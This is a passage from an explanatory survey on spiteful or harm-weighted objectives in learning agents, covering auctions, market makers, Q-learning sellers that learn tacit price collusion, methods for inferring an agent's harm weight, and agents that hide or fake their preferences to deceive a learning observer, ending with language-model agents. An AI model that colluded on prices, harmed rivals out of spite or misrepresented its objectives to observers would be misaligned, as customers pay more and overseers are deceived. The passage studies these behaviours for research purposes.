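The results depended on how much the market makers could relearn. In one comparison, the venue either concentrated its interventions in low-risk periods or made the same interventions at random times. When the market makers could make only limited adjustments to their policies, customers' costs in low-risk periods were 0.040 ticks lower with concentrated interventions than with random timing (a tick is the smallest possible price change). When the market makers could retrain completely, the estimated difference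 was 0.114 ticks, but this estimate was much less certain.

Researchers could test harm weights in the same way. They would train several pairs of self-interested agents, copy each pair several times, and give one agent in each copy a different harm weight. Both agents would then continue to learn. If the price-competition model is right, the harmful agent's profit would fall as its opponent adapted.

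Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, used almost the same lottery, with a decay rate of 1.5, but trained all the market makers together. They usually repeated training ten times per setting. Their agents had no harm term, because the study was about how market makers respond to a better-informed rival.

Profit against frozen opponents can be misleading. In one check, Oberle and colleagues froze two of three agents and trained a new one to replace the third. The new agent, which had first learned without seeing its competitors' quotes, earned 12 to 25 more per episode than the agent it replaced, which had earned around 40 to 45. Training all the agents together never led to this strategy, and the researchers conclude that the gain appears to depend on opponents that don't adapt. B2's profit against A may also depend on A not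 adapting.

Their market also includes a background quote from other traders, which gives customers an alternative if every agent's price is poor. With that alternative, A would have lost business by quoting 2.5 even before any rival arrived, so its profit with B1 would have been a lower baseline for measuring the harm B2 caused.

Real customers create another problem for an agent that tries to take every order. Some know more than the market maker, and buy just before the price rises or sell just before it falls. This is called adverse selection. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, argues that simulators with random prices and modelled chances of trading tend to understate it. Lejmi trained market makers on recorded orders from Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on future events. In the regular tests on unseen data, every configuration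 lost money on average. The best lost 4.3 ticks per episode and the standard one lost 46.1. Each result came from a single training run.

In Wang and colleagues' simulated market, prices move independently of customers' orders, so no customer knows more than the agents about where the price is going. B2 could therefore win 84% of the orders without attracting better-informed customers. In a real market, its tight quotes would leave it less margin to cover losses to such customers, so suppressing A would probably cost B2 more than the 13.6 it gave up in the simulation.

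## Who gains when competitors are rewarded for hurting each other?

When competitors hurt each other, the people they trade with often benefit. In the market-making study, for example, customers got narrower spreads when one agent was a pure suppressor. In a simple auction, we can calculate how much of the bidders' loss goes to the seller.

### Two equally spiteful bidders

Suppose two bidders want the same item. Each knows only its own value for the item, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bid wins. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's bid.

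To find the first-price equilibrium, measure values in hundreds of dollars and suppose the rival always bids a fraction k of its value. A bid of b then wins with probability b/k. If the rival wins with a value of v₂, it keeps (1 − k)v₂, which costs a bidder with harm weight s an amount s(1 − k)v₂. Balancing a higher chance of winning against a higher price gives

b = v / (2 − s(1 − k)/k)

In a symmetric equilibrium, this bid must equal k · v, so k = (1 + s)/(2 + s). The bids that Morgan and colleagues derive for the two formats are

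- first-price: b = (1 + s) · v / (2 + s)
- second-price: b = ((1 + s) · v + s) / (1 + 2s)

Suppose one bidder values the item at $80 and the other at $40. If both are self-interested, they bid $40 and $20 in the first-price auction and their full values in the second-price auction, so the winner pays $40 in either format. At s = 1, the first-price bids rise to $53 and $27, and the winner pays $53. The second-price bids rise to $87 and $60, and the winner pays $60.

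Both second-price bids are now above the bidders' values. A self-interested bidder has no reason to do this, because its bid affects only whether it wins, not what it pays. But if it loses, its bid sets the rival's price. Suppose a bidder with a value of $40 bids $41. This hurts the bidder only if the rival bids between $40 and $41, in which case it wins and overpays by less than a dollar. If the rival bids more than $41, which is far more likely, the rival pays an extra dollar. The incentive is strongest for bidders with low values, who usually lose. A bidder with a value of $100 never overbids, because no rival can have a higher value.

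Overbidding can cost the winner money. At s = 1, bidders with values of $30 and $20 bid $53 and $47 in the second-price auction, so the winner pays $47 for something worth $30 to it.

The next table averages over all possible values.

| Harm weight s | Seller's revenue, first-price | Seller's revenue, second-price | Each bidder's profit, first-price | Each bidder's profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
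| 0 | $33.3 | $33.3 | $16.7 | $16.7 |
| 0.5 | $40.0 | $50.0 | $13.3 | $8.3 |
| 1 | $44.4 | $55.6 | $11.1 | $5.6 |
| 3 | $53.3 | $61.9 | $6.7 | $2.4 |
| Pure suppressors | $66.7 | $66.7 | $0 | $0 |

The bidder with the higher value still wins every time, so the seller gains exactly what the bidders lose from spite. In the stag hunt and in chicken, however, nobody received the payoffs that spiteful players destroyed.

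Brandt and colleagues proved that the two formats raise equal revenue only when all bidders are entirely self-interested or entirely malicious. In this example, the second-price auction raises more by

$100 · s / ((1 + 2s)(2 + s))

This is zero at s = 0, peaks at $11.1 at s = 1, and approaches zero again as s grows. A second-price bidder can raise its rival's price without raising its own, whereas a first-price bidder that bids more also pays more when it wins. This difference matters only to a bidder that wants both to hurt its rival and to keep its own money, because self-interested bidders gain nothing from raising a rival's price and pure suppressors don't care what they pay. A designer who tested only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that the format makes no difference.

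With n bidders and a weight of s on the rivals' average profit, the first-price bid becomes (n − 1 + s) · v / (n + s). Raising s from 0 to 1 therefore raises first-price bids as much as adding one self-interested bidder. Second-price overbidding shrinks as n grows, because a loser's bid reduces the profit of only one of its n − 1 rivals. Brandt and colleagues find that the second-price bid doesn't depend on n, but they put a fixed weight on the sum of rivals' profits instead of the average.

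In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Morgan and colleagues find an equilibrium in which nobody overbids while three or more bidders remain, because anyone who drops out at that stage doesn't set the final price. The last two bidders then behave as they would in a sealed second-price auction.

### When one bidder is more spiteful

Spite can waste value when bidders have different harm weights. Morgan and colleagues show that in a second-price auction against a self-interested rival, which bids its true value, a bidder with s = 1 does best by bidding halfway between its own value and $100. A bidder that values the item at $40 therefore bids $70 and beats a rival that values it at $60.

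In these auctions, the seller's revenue is $45.8, up from $33.3 when both bidders are self-interested. The spiteful bidder's average profit falls from $16.7 to $12.5, and its rival's falls from $16.7 to $4.2. The bidders together lose $16.7 but the seller gains only $12.5, because the bidder that values the item less wins a quarter of the time.

The spiteful bidder's own profit falls, so it isn't exploiting its rival. In a second-price auction, a self-interested bidder's best reply to any opponent is to bid its true value, so it doesn't lower its bid when its rival is spiteful. Adding a harm term to a bidder's objective therefore can't raise that bidder's profit.

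Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, extended the analysis to two bidders with any pair of weights between 0 and 1. They found that each bids as if both had the same weight, but not its true one:

expressed weight of A = s_A · (1 − s_B) / (1 − s_A)

Weights of 0.1 and 0.7 become 0.03 and 2.1, so the difference between the bidders grows. In a first-price auction, this happens because a less spiteful rival bids further below its value and keeps more profit when it wins, which leaves the more spiteful bidder more profit to take away.

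In their first-price example with these weights, the more spiteful bidder values the item at $70 and bids $53, beating a less spiteful bidder who values it at $90 and bids $46. But under the same formulas, the less spiteful bidder never bids more than $51. The more spiteful bidder could have bid $51 and still been sure of winning, so the bids are not an exact equilibrium.

This problem also casts doubt on Sharma and Sandholm's finding that first-price auctions can raise more revenue than second-price ones when spite is very unequal. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they report revenues equivalent to $63 in the first-price auction and $49 in the second-price one. The $63 comes from a formula that gives the more spiteful bidder a more than 100% chance of winning when its value is high. Correcting only that error gives about $50 and $46 respectively. If the more spiteful bidder also stopped bidding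 more than it needed to, first-price revenue would fall to about $41. We would need the exact equilibrium to know which auction raises more.

The seller's gain also depends on what the bidders know. Suppose two bidders with s = 0.1 know that their values are $5 and $10. The $5 bidder would rather lose than pay more than about $5.50, and the $10 bidder would rather win at any price up to about $9.50. Any price between those two can be an equilibrium in a first-price auction. In an English auction, the price reaches $9.50 because the $5 bidder can keep bidding until then without risk of winning. With self-interested bidders, the bidding would stop at $5.

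People seem to use such information. Aradhye and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which participants tended to overbid when they thought their opponents had much higher values.

### Auctions that leave no room for spite

Governments selling spectrum have sometimes gained. Aradhye and colleagues describe the Swiss spectrum auction of 2012, in which Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for an inferior bundle of frequencies. In Austria a year later, aggressive bidding raised €2 billion, a sum that surprised the regulator. In some spectrum auctions, once a bidder's own bundle is secure, its further bids only raise what others pay, so it can harm rivals at no cost to itself.

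Aradhye and colleagues proved that only one kind of auction rules out this free harm while still making it safe and optimal for bidders to report their true values. In this auction, the seller puts the bidders in a fixed order and offers each a price set in advance, and the first to accept gets the item. A losing bidder can't raise the winner's price because the price doesn't depend on anyone's bid.

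If an auction must treat all bidders alike, or must never sell to a bidder who bid less than another, it can be spite-proof only by never selling anything.

In our example, the seller's best sequence of offers is $62.50 to one bidder and then, if that bidder refuses, $50 to the other. This earns $39 on average, more than the $33 from self-interested bidders in an ordinary auction, although the item goes unsold 31% of the time. But it is less than the $44 or $56 that two bidders with s = 1 would pay, so a seller may prefer not to be protected from spiteful bidders. In *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, Tang and Sandholm (2012) designed the auction that earns the seller the most from such bidders, in which the seller sometimes pays the losers.

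Fixed offers also don't stop bidders who are willing to lose money to harm a rival. If the first bidder refuses, the second makes an average profit of $12.50. A first bidder with s = 1 will therefore accept the $62.50 offer whenever it values the item above $50, losing up to $12.50 to keep its rival from getting it. Aradhye and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because their bidders use spite only as a tie-breaker.

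### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

When the competitors are sellers, customers stand to gain from the conflict. How much they gain depends on what they would have paid otherwise, and self-interested sellers don't always compete hard.

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that two sellers using Q-learning learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating. Q-learning keeps a table of the long-run profit to expect from each price in each situation. The sellers chose among 15 prices and observed only the previous period's prices. The competitive price here is the one each seller would charge in the one-period equilibrium, about 1.47. A monopolist would have charged about 1.93. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. Quanta Magazine's *The Game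 Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the result as high prices backed by a mutual threat of a price war.

Researchers still disagree about whether that threat is real. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, and prices settled two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They then froze the sellers' pricing rules and calculated the most profitable deviation from the high price. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best longer deviation raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Forcing a seller to raise its price also made its rival lower its price, which is odd for a rule meant to punish undercutting.

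Tran and Yu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copied a running market, forced one seller to cut its price in the copy, and compared the outcome with the original. Q-learning sellers responded with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the deviation lost money. The two results are compatible because Tran and Yu tested one-period cuts, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso considered every possible deviation. The learned response deters a simple one-period cut but not longer, well-planned undercutting, which the algorithms never discover.

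Customers pay the high price in either case. The original sellers needed about a million periods to learn to charge it, which could take decades if prices change hourly. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reduced this to about 50,000 periods, or six years, with a more modern algorithm. In 36% of the cases tested, one-period deviations weren't profitable. Frick also cites evidence from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms but didn't change significantly when only one station did.

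### Could a harm weight break up a cartel?

In theory, a harm weight should make high prices harder to sustain. In the earlier example, where the firms sell 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units and have no costs, two self-interested firms charge 4 in equilibrium, while a cartel charges 6. Suppose both firms charge 6 until one of them cuts its price, and from then on both charge the one-period equilibrium price for their harm weight. The table shows a firm's effective reward per period in each case, and how much it must value next period's reward relative to this period's for the cartel to hold.

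| Harm weight s | Both charge 6 | Best price cut against 6 | After the cartel collapses | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 40.5 | 32 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 28.1 | 14.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 19.8 | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 0 | Impossible |

A price cut becomes more tempting because it also takes profit from the rival, and the cartel becomes less valuable because each firm dislikes the other's share. At s = 1 the firms have no shared interest. But learning algorithms might not follow this theory, since the ones above kept their prices high even when they could have profited by deviating.

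A designer can also discourage collusion without rewarding harm. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) penalise a seller according to how much its behaviour after a rival undercuts it differs from its behaviour after the rival cooperates. The penalty applies to sellers that retaliate, but not to those that always charge the competitive price. Combined with a second adjustment that nudges the learners towards competitive play, it substantially reduced collusion among Q-learning agents, whether they chose prices or quantities.

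### Practising on past defeats

Rivals' results can affect prices even when they aren't part of the reward. Many algorithms learn repeatedly from stored steps, a method called experience replay. *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay* (Han, 2021; rewritten in 2025) changed which stored steps a pricing algorithm learns from.

In the 2025 version, called relative experience replay, each seller also tracks a score comparing its profit with its rival's for each combination of situation and price. It attaches this score to the stored record, which affects how often it replays that record. A coefficient λ sets the direction and strength of the effect. With a positive λ, the seller more often replays steps on which its rival charged less and earned more. Han calls such a seller tolerant of underperformance. A negative λ represents aversion to underperformance. The reward is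 always the seller's own profit, so we can't convert λ into a harm weight s.

Han tested this in the market Calvano and colleagues had used, with ten training runs per setting. The outcome measure is 0 if sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit.

| Sellers | λ | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.47 |

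With two sellers and λ = −0.002, most outcomes were below zero, so prices were slightly below the competitive level. Han attributes this to the lower risk of falling behind when charging low prices. The seller with the lower price usually earns more in this market, so a seller that mostly replays its successes learns mostly about low prices. A seller that replays its defeats gets more practice with high prices, and two such sellers can learn that high prices are profitable when both charge them.

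Han also used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Sellers with λ = 0 already stayed near the competitive price, and a negative λ made little difference. Sellers needed a much larger positive λ to approach monopoly profits.

The comparison with ordinary Q-learning is less clear. At λ = 0, the table-based sellers learned only from the latest step, while the others drew eight steps at a time from a memory of 1,000. A difference between λ = 0 and λ = 0.02 could therefore come partly from the larger memory. This doesn't affect the comparison between positive and negative λ.

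The 2021 abstract appears to contradict these results, since it states that "relative performance concerns also stabilize the collusion". In that version, a seller learned only from periods in which it had failed to outperform its rival, on the reasoning that a firm that cares about its ranking should study its failures. Prices rose well above the competitive level. A positive λ in the 2025 version does much the same thing less strictly, but Han calls it tolerance instead of concern. Both versions therefore find that focusing on defeats raises prices, and the 2025 version adds that a negative λ lowers them.

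Neither version shows what a harm weight would do. Aversion to underperformance lowered prices, as a harm weight does in the price-setting example, but by changing which experiences the sellers learned from. If a rival's pricing rule were fixed, a different sample of experiences would mostly change how fast a seller learns, while a harm weight would still change which price is best.

### When a rival leaves the market

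Low prices may not last if they drive a seller out of business. Suppose each firm in the price-setting example has fixed costs of 30 per period. Two self-interested firms earn 32 each before those costs, so they can stay in business. Two relative-payoff agents charge 3 and earn only 27 each before those costs, so they lose money. If one firm leaves, the survivor has no rival to hurt, and the harm term no longer holds its price down. It faces demand of 18 − 1.5p and charges 6.

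The next table shows customers' surplus, which is the most they would have paid for what they buy minus what they actually pay.

| Market | Price | Customers' surplus per period |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel of two firms | 6 | 36 |
| Two self-interested firms | 4 | 64 |
| Two relative-payoff firms | 3 | 81 |
| One surviving firm | 6 | 27 |

If the firms would otherwise have competed normally, customers gain 17 in each period of the price war and lose 37 in each period of monopoly, so they gain overall only if the war lasts more than twice as long as the monopoly. If the firms would otherwise have run a cartel, customers gain 45 per period of war and lose only 9 per period of monopoly, so one period of war makes up for five of monopoly. The same harm weight can therefore help customers in a market prone to collusion and hurt them in one that was already competitive. The net effect also depends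 on how quickly a new firm can enter.

Self-interested agents can also drive rivals out. In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025) trained three sellers in a market where a low price attracts customers who stay for later rounds. Sellers that lost too many customers had to leave. In one case, a seller with a cost of 0.51 faced two rivals with costs of 0.8. It began by pricing close to its own cost and pushed one rival out by the third of four rounds, after which both remaining sellers raised their prices. The sellers' strategies were close to an equilibrium, so the pursuit of profit was enough to explain the harm without spite.

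Customers sometimes gained overall because the early price cuts helped them more than the later increases hurt them. Total welfare could also rise, especially when inefficient sellers left. But the game lasted only four rounds, which left little time for high prices after a rival's exit. A longer game with no new entrants could leave customers worse off overall.

Lawyers call this strategy predatory pricing. US courts usually ask whether the predator could later recoup its losses, and if it can't, customers keep the benefit of the low prices. *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion* (2023) argues that algorithms weaken the case for this test. An algorithm that can charge different customers different prices can offer discounts only where they will hurt a rival, so predation costs less and its losses are easier to recover. A spiteful agent might start a price war even if it expected never to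 recover its losses, and it would still raise its price if its rival left.

Auction sellers run the same risk if spiteful bidding bankrupts a bidder. In the second-price example, raising both bidders' harm weights from 0 to 1 increases the seller's average revenue from $33 to $56. If one bidder then leaves and the seller has set no minimum price, the other gets the item for free. The seller needs the extra revenue from three auctions with two spiteful bidders to make up for the revenue lost in two auctions with only one bidder.

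## Can other agents detect a spiteful objective and respond to it?

Other agents can sometimes estimate a rival's harm weight from its behaviour, but they usually need to observe it against several different opponents, because its behaviour against just one often has two possible explanations.

Suppose that, of the two price-setting firms from earlier, firm 2 always charges 4 and firm 1 charges 3.5. With harm weight s, firm 1's best price is 3 + (1 − s) · p₂/4, so a price of 3.5 implies s = 0.5. But firm 1's best price is also 3.5 if it is self-interested and earns an extra 1 on every sale that nobody else can see, perhaps by selling accessories. Firm 2 sees the same price in both cases, so it cannot tell spite from self-interest however long it watches.

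Pairing the two firms with a different opponent can distinguish them. Against a firm that charges 6, the spiteful firm would charge 3.75 and the accessory seller 4. The accessory income lowers the price by the same amount against any opponent, but the effect of spite grows with the opponent's price, because each lost customer then costs the opponent more.

In some games, an agent's choices reveal almost nothing about its weight s. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best for any s above −1/2, so a defector might be selfish, spiteful or even mildly altruistic. When one player divides a fixed sum, keeping everything is best for any s above −1. *Paranoia and the social representation of others* acknowledges that motives in this kind of game are ambiguous between self-interest and intent to harm.

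People judge a partner's motives even when the behaviour is ambiguous. In *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*, Moutoussis, Barnby and colleagues (2024) had 73 participants watch on-screen partners either share ten pence equally or keep it all, and rate the partner's self-interest and intent to harm after each split. In the model that best fitted these ratings, participants quickly classified a partner as beneficial or harmful, then refined that judgement. A selfish agent may therefore get a reputation for spite that its behaviour doesn't justify.

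### Watching an agent in several groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis studied this problem in Markov games. Each agent has an intrinsic reward that depends on the state and its own action, and a harm weight on the other agents' average reward. An observer sees only states and actions and tries to recover both the reward and the weight. For their theory, they assume that agents play a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent chooses better actions more often but still makes some mistakes.

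An observer that sees only one group can't uniquely determine the agents' intrinsic rewards, even if it knows every agent's weight. The potential-based reward described earlier doesn't change behaviour, so the observer can't tell whether it is there.

Changing an agent's partners changes what its actions lead to, so a hidden reward that made no difference in one group will usually make a difference in another. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if every agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can recover each weight exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. In a two-player game, three agents can be enough, because each can be paired with the other two. The proof requires agents to know each other's intrinsic rewards and to apply the same weight to everyone.

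With limited data, the observer has to estimate. Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods, which start from a prior (how plausible each combination of rewards and weights seems in advance) and update it as they see more actions:

- The direct method computes the equilibrium for each candidate combination and checks how well it predicts the observed actions.
- The policy-oriented method first estimates the agents' policies from their actions, then looks for rewards and weights that would make those policies nearly optimal. It doesn't assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

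They tested both on random three-player games with 512 states, using four agents and 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. The table shows the squared error in the estimated weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. MAMQL and MAAIRL are existing methods that learn from one group.

| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
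| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

The policy-oriented method was also faster, taking about 6 minutes against 103 for the direct method. If random guessing means picking a weight uniformly between −5 and 5, the range in these experiments, its error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in the weight. That is precise enough to distinguish an altruist from an agent with s = 3, but not a self-interested agent from one with s = 0.5.

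The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, probably because the prior supplied information that the data didn't. In a separate test with a nearly uniform prior over rewards, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses.

### A "kind" agent that does harm

Villin and Dimitrakakis also used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which chefs cook and deliver soup together. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One earned points for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All were selfish or mildly spiteful, with s between 0 and 0.25.

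After estimating the chefs' rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner that maximised that chef's estimated reward plus a chosen weight times the other chef's estimated reward. They measured the error by comparing the human-role chef's payoff with what it would have earned beside a partner that knew the true rewards. Averaged over the full range of weights, the error was 0.025 when the policy-oriented method had seen all three pairs, 0.330 when it had seen the same amount of data from one pair, and 0.450 for MAMQL.

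With MAMQL, making the AI partner more altruistic didn't help the other chef and sometimes lowered that chef's payoff. For example, a chef might block the cooking pot to harm a colleague, and an observer who has seen only that pair may conclude that the chef likes standing by the pot. An AI partner designed to please this chef would then leave the chef standing there, even though the chef wants soup delivered.

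The policy-oriented method avoided this mainly by getting the intrinsic rewards right. Its error for the weights was 0.008, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26 under the same assumption about random guessing. That is as large as the chefs' whole range of weights, so the method probably couldn't tell which chefs were mildly spiteful. The chefs also behaved according to the model's assumptions and didn't try to hide anything.

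### Offering a chance to do harm

An observer who can design the situation doesn't need several groups. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, ran second-price auctions in which participants learned the highest initial bid before making their final bids. A losing bidder could then raise their bid to just below the highest one, making the winner pay more without risking winning the auction themselves. Anyone who lost could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price.

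Participants made 383 final bids that were too low to win. In nearly 70% of these cases, they either did no harm or did as much as they could. Five participants did the maximum harm at every opportunity, and six never did any.

A linear harm weight predicts this all-or-nothing pattern. If harming the rival doesn't reduce the agent's own profit, any positive s makes the maximum harm the best choice, so the test shows whether s is positive but not how large it is. To measure its size, the observer has to make the agent give up profit to do harm. An agent that will give up 1 unit of profit to reduce its rival's by 4, but not to reduce it by 2, has a harm weight between 0.25 and 0.5, if the harm brings it no later profit.

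### Choosing an opponent

Fasoulakis and colleagues tested whether a self-interested agent could learn its opponents' weights and use them to choose whom to play. They created one random symmetric game with 15 actions per player and 100 opponents with weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The learner played 10,000 rounds against each opponent, choosing its own actions at random and counting the opponent's actions.

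Each opponent used a fixed mixture of actions, calculated from its own weight and the learner's. The learner calculated the mixture that each of 21 possible weights would produce and picked the weight whose mixture was closest to the action frequencies it observed. It identified every opponent's weight, at least to the nearest tenth. One pairing per opponent was enough because the learner already knew the payoffs and how opponents chose their strategies, and had to infer only the weight.

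The learner then chose the type of opponent against which it expected to earn the most, which was moderately spiteful, with s = 0.5.

| Opponents | Learner's average payoff |
|---|---|
| All 100, while the learner played at random | 0.517 |
| The chosen opponent, s = 0.5 | 0.545 |
| More spiteful, s above 0.5 | 0.542 |
| Strongly altruistic, s below −0.5 | 0.530 |

The increase from 0.517 to 0.545 overstates the value of choosing an opponent, because the learner also stopped playing at random. The advantage over playing altruists was only 0.015, or about 3%.

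A selfish agent can earn more against a spiteful opponent than against an altruistic one, as a simple game shows. Two firms use an old technical standard and earn 2 each. If both switched to a new one, they would earn 3 each. If only one switches, it earns 1.5 and the other earns 0. An altruistic firm may stay with the old standard because leaving would hurt its partner, and a selfish partner will then stay too. A spiteful firm with s = 0.5 would switch, accepting a loss of 0.5 to make its partner lose 2. The partner then does best by switching too, and both earn 3.

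In other games, altruists are better opponents. Fasoulakis and colleagues give an example in which a selfish player earns 1 against a selfish opponent and 4 against an altruistic one (s = −1). Their experiment used a single random game, and different random payoffs could have reversed the ranking, so we can't infer from it how often spiteful opponents are preferable.

An agent can use what it learns about an opponent's weight in one game to identify that weight faster in another. In a small test, an agent that first played 3 rounds of a three-action game then needed 53 rounds of a ten-action game to identify its opponent's weight. An agent that played only the ten-action game needed 706 rounds.

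### Leaving, retreating or standing firm

An agent that can choose its partners may not need to know how they weigh profit against harm. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection (2026)* describes a rule called Out-for-Tat, under which two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each gets a new partner at random. If half the population always cooperates and the rest always defect, a cooperator has a 50% chance of a cooperative partner in the first round, 75% in the second and 88% in the third. A defector's chance stays at 50%. The rule works equally well against greedy and spiteful defectors because it depends only on actions.

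Agents can also learn which partners to choose. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation (2026)*, each agent has a separate neural network for this. If the same two agents never meet twice, they need information about each other from other agents. The language-model agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate (2026)* post a public assessment of their opponent after every round. These assessments combine evidence from many pairings, which is needed to identify how much weight an agent puts on harming rivals, although a spiteful agent could post false ones.

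Reinforcement learning can produce this use of reputation without a special rule. Baker trained agents in groups of three, where they took turns playing the prisoner's dilemma in pairs while the third watched. In a test, one agent sat out until the last round and then played an opponent it had never faced. The agent defected much more often if the opponent had always defected than if the opponent had always cooperated.

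Firms usually can't choose their competitors, so they have to adjust their own play. In the earlier quantity game, a self-interested rival facing an agent with s = 1 does best by cutting its output from 4 to 3, and that cut makes spite profitable.

A designer who expected the rival to keep its output unchanged would have no reason to add a harm term. But the rival has to commit to this, because cutting output is more profitable once the spiteful agent is in the market. Giving the rival a harm weight of 1/3 would commit it, since its best reply to the spiteful agent's output of 6 would then be to stay at 4.

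### Hiding a harm weight

An agent has a reason to hide its spite if its partners would abandon it for being spiteful. In the earlier stag hunt, a hunter with s = 0.5 gets an effective reward of 2 from hunting stag with a partner and 3 from deserting that partner. If the partner responds by hunting hares from then on, the spiteful hunter gets only 1 in every later round. It does better by continuing to hunt stag if it values a reward in the next round more than half as much as the same reward now. As long as neither hunter expects the game to end, an observer can't tell the spiteful hunter from a self-interested one, and its partner loses nothing, but the spiteful hunter would desert in a known final round.

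A hidden weight has no value as a commitment, as the quantity game showed earlier, so an agent that wants its rival to retreat has to reveal the weight. Even that may fail, because *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that a small amount of noise in what the rival observes removes the advantage of committing first. If the rival is sure that the agent will produce 6, it treats any other observation as an error and still produces 3. The agent can then earn more by secretly switching to 4.5, so the rival has no good reason to be sure of 6.

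But Bagwell considered only equilibria in which nobody randomises. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that his game also has an equilibrium with some randomisation that preserves nearly all the advantage when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested Bagwell's prediction in the laboratory, and the behaviour of experienced players didn't support it.

Costly observation creates a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, if the rival must pay even a small cost to observe the first mover, payoffs are the same as if it couldn't observe the first mover at all. The rival has no reason to pay for an observation it can already predict. These results matter less for a frozen policy in a long repeated game, where the rival sees the agent's output every round for free and the noise averages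 out.

### Pretending to be spiteful

A selfish agent may also gain by faking spite. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender that uses an attacker's choices to learn the attacker's preferences, then commits to a guarding schedule. In one example, a single guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 from target A or 1 from target B.

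If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender guards A three quarters of the time, and the attacker earns 0.75 on average. If the attacker acts like a pure suppressor, which cares only about the defender's losses, it appears to find both targets equally attractive. The defender then guards each half the time, and the attacker earns 1.5 by attacking A. Gan and colleagues prove that in this class of games, the attacker can always do as well as possible by deceiving the defender into using the schedule the defender would choose against its worst possible opponent. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agent can compute nearly optimal false preferences in a wider range of games.

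The defender can make the pretence unprofitable by guarding B slightly less than half the time. A real suppressor would then attack B, so the impostor must also attack B to pass as one. It earns only about 0.5, less than it would have earned honestly.

Deception may evolve over many generations. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, modelled agents that can give up some payoff to become more sophisticated, which lets them sometimes deceive less sophisticated opponents about their preferences and plans. When deception fails, the agents see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin proved that in almost all games, only outcomes with the highest possible total payoff can be stable, however little payoff agents give up to become more sophisticated.

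Mutual spite in the quantity game fails this test, as it did when every preference was observable. The efficient outcome, in which each agent produces 3, isn't necessarily stable either, because an agent that secretly produced 4.5 would earn 20.25 instead of 18. Under Heller and Mohlin's condition, the efficient outcome is stable only if the effective cost of deceiving a naive opponent exceeds that gain of 2.25.

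## Do language-model agents show spite, and could training produce it by accident?

A language model is a neural network trained to produce text. It becomes an agent when a program acts on what it writes, for example by charging the price it names. Such an agent would be spiteful if training had left it with a preference for others' losses, so that it did harm without being asked and without gaining anything. An agent may also harm a rival without spite, either because it is instructed to win or because its instructions mention only profit and the harm is profitable.

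### Instructions to win

Researchers have given language models hostile instructions since at least 2023, when Abdelnabi and colleagues studied compromising, greedy and sabotaging negotiators. Another study that year compared selfish negotiators with fair ones. Newer experiments often specify a social value orientation in the prompt. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), models with a "competitive" persona have an orientation angle between −12° and −45°, equivalent to a harm weight s between 0.21 and 1. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses the same −12° cut-off to classify people as competitive.

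Models do act on such descriptions. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) explained the measure to models playing a resource-trading game and gave each one an angle. Models with lower angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. But the low angles covered both self-interested and competitive players, so a rejected trade could have come from greed or spite.

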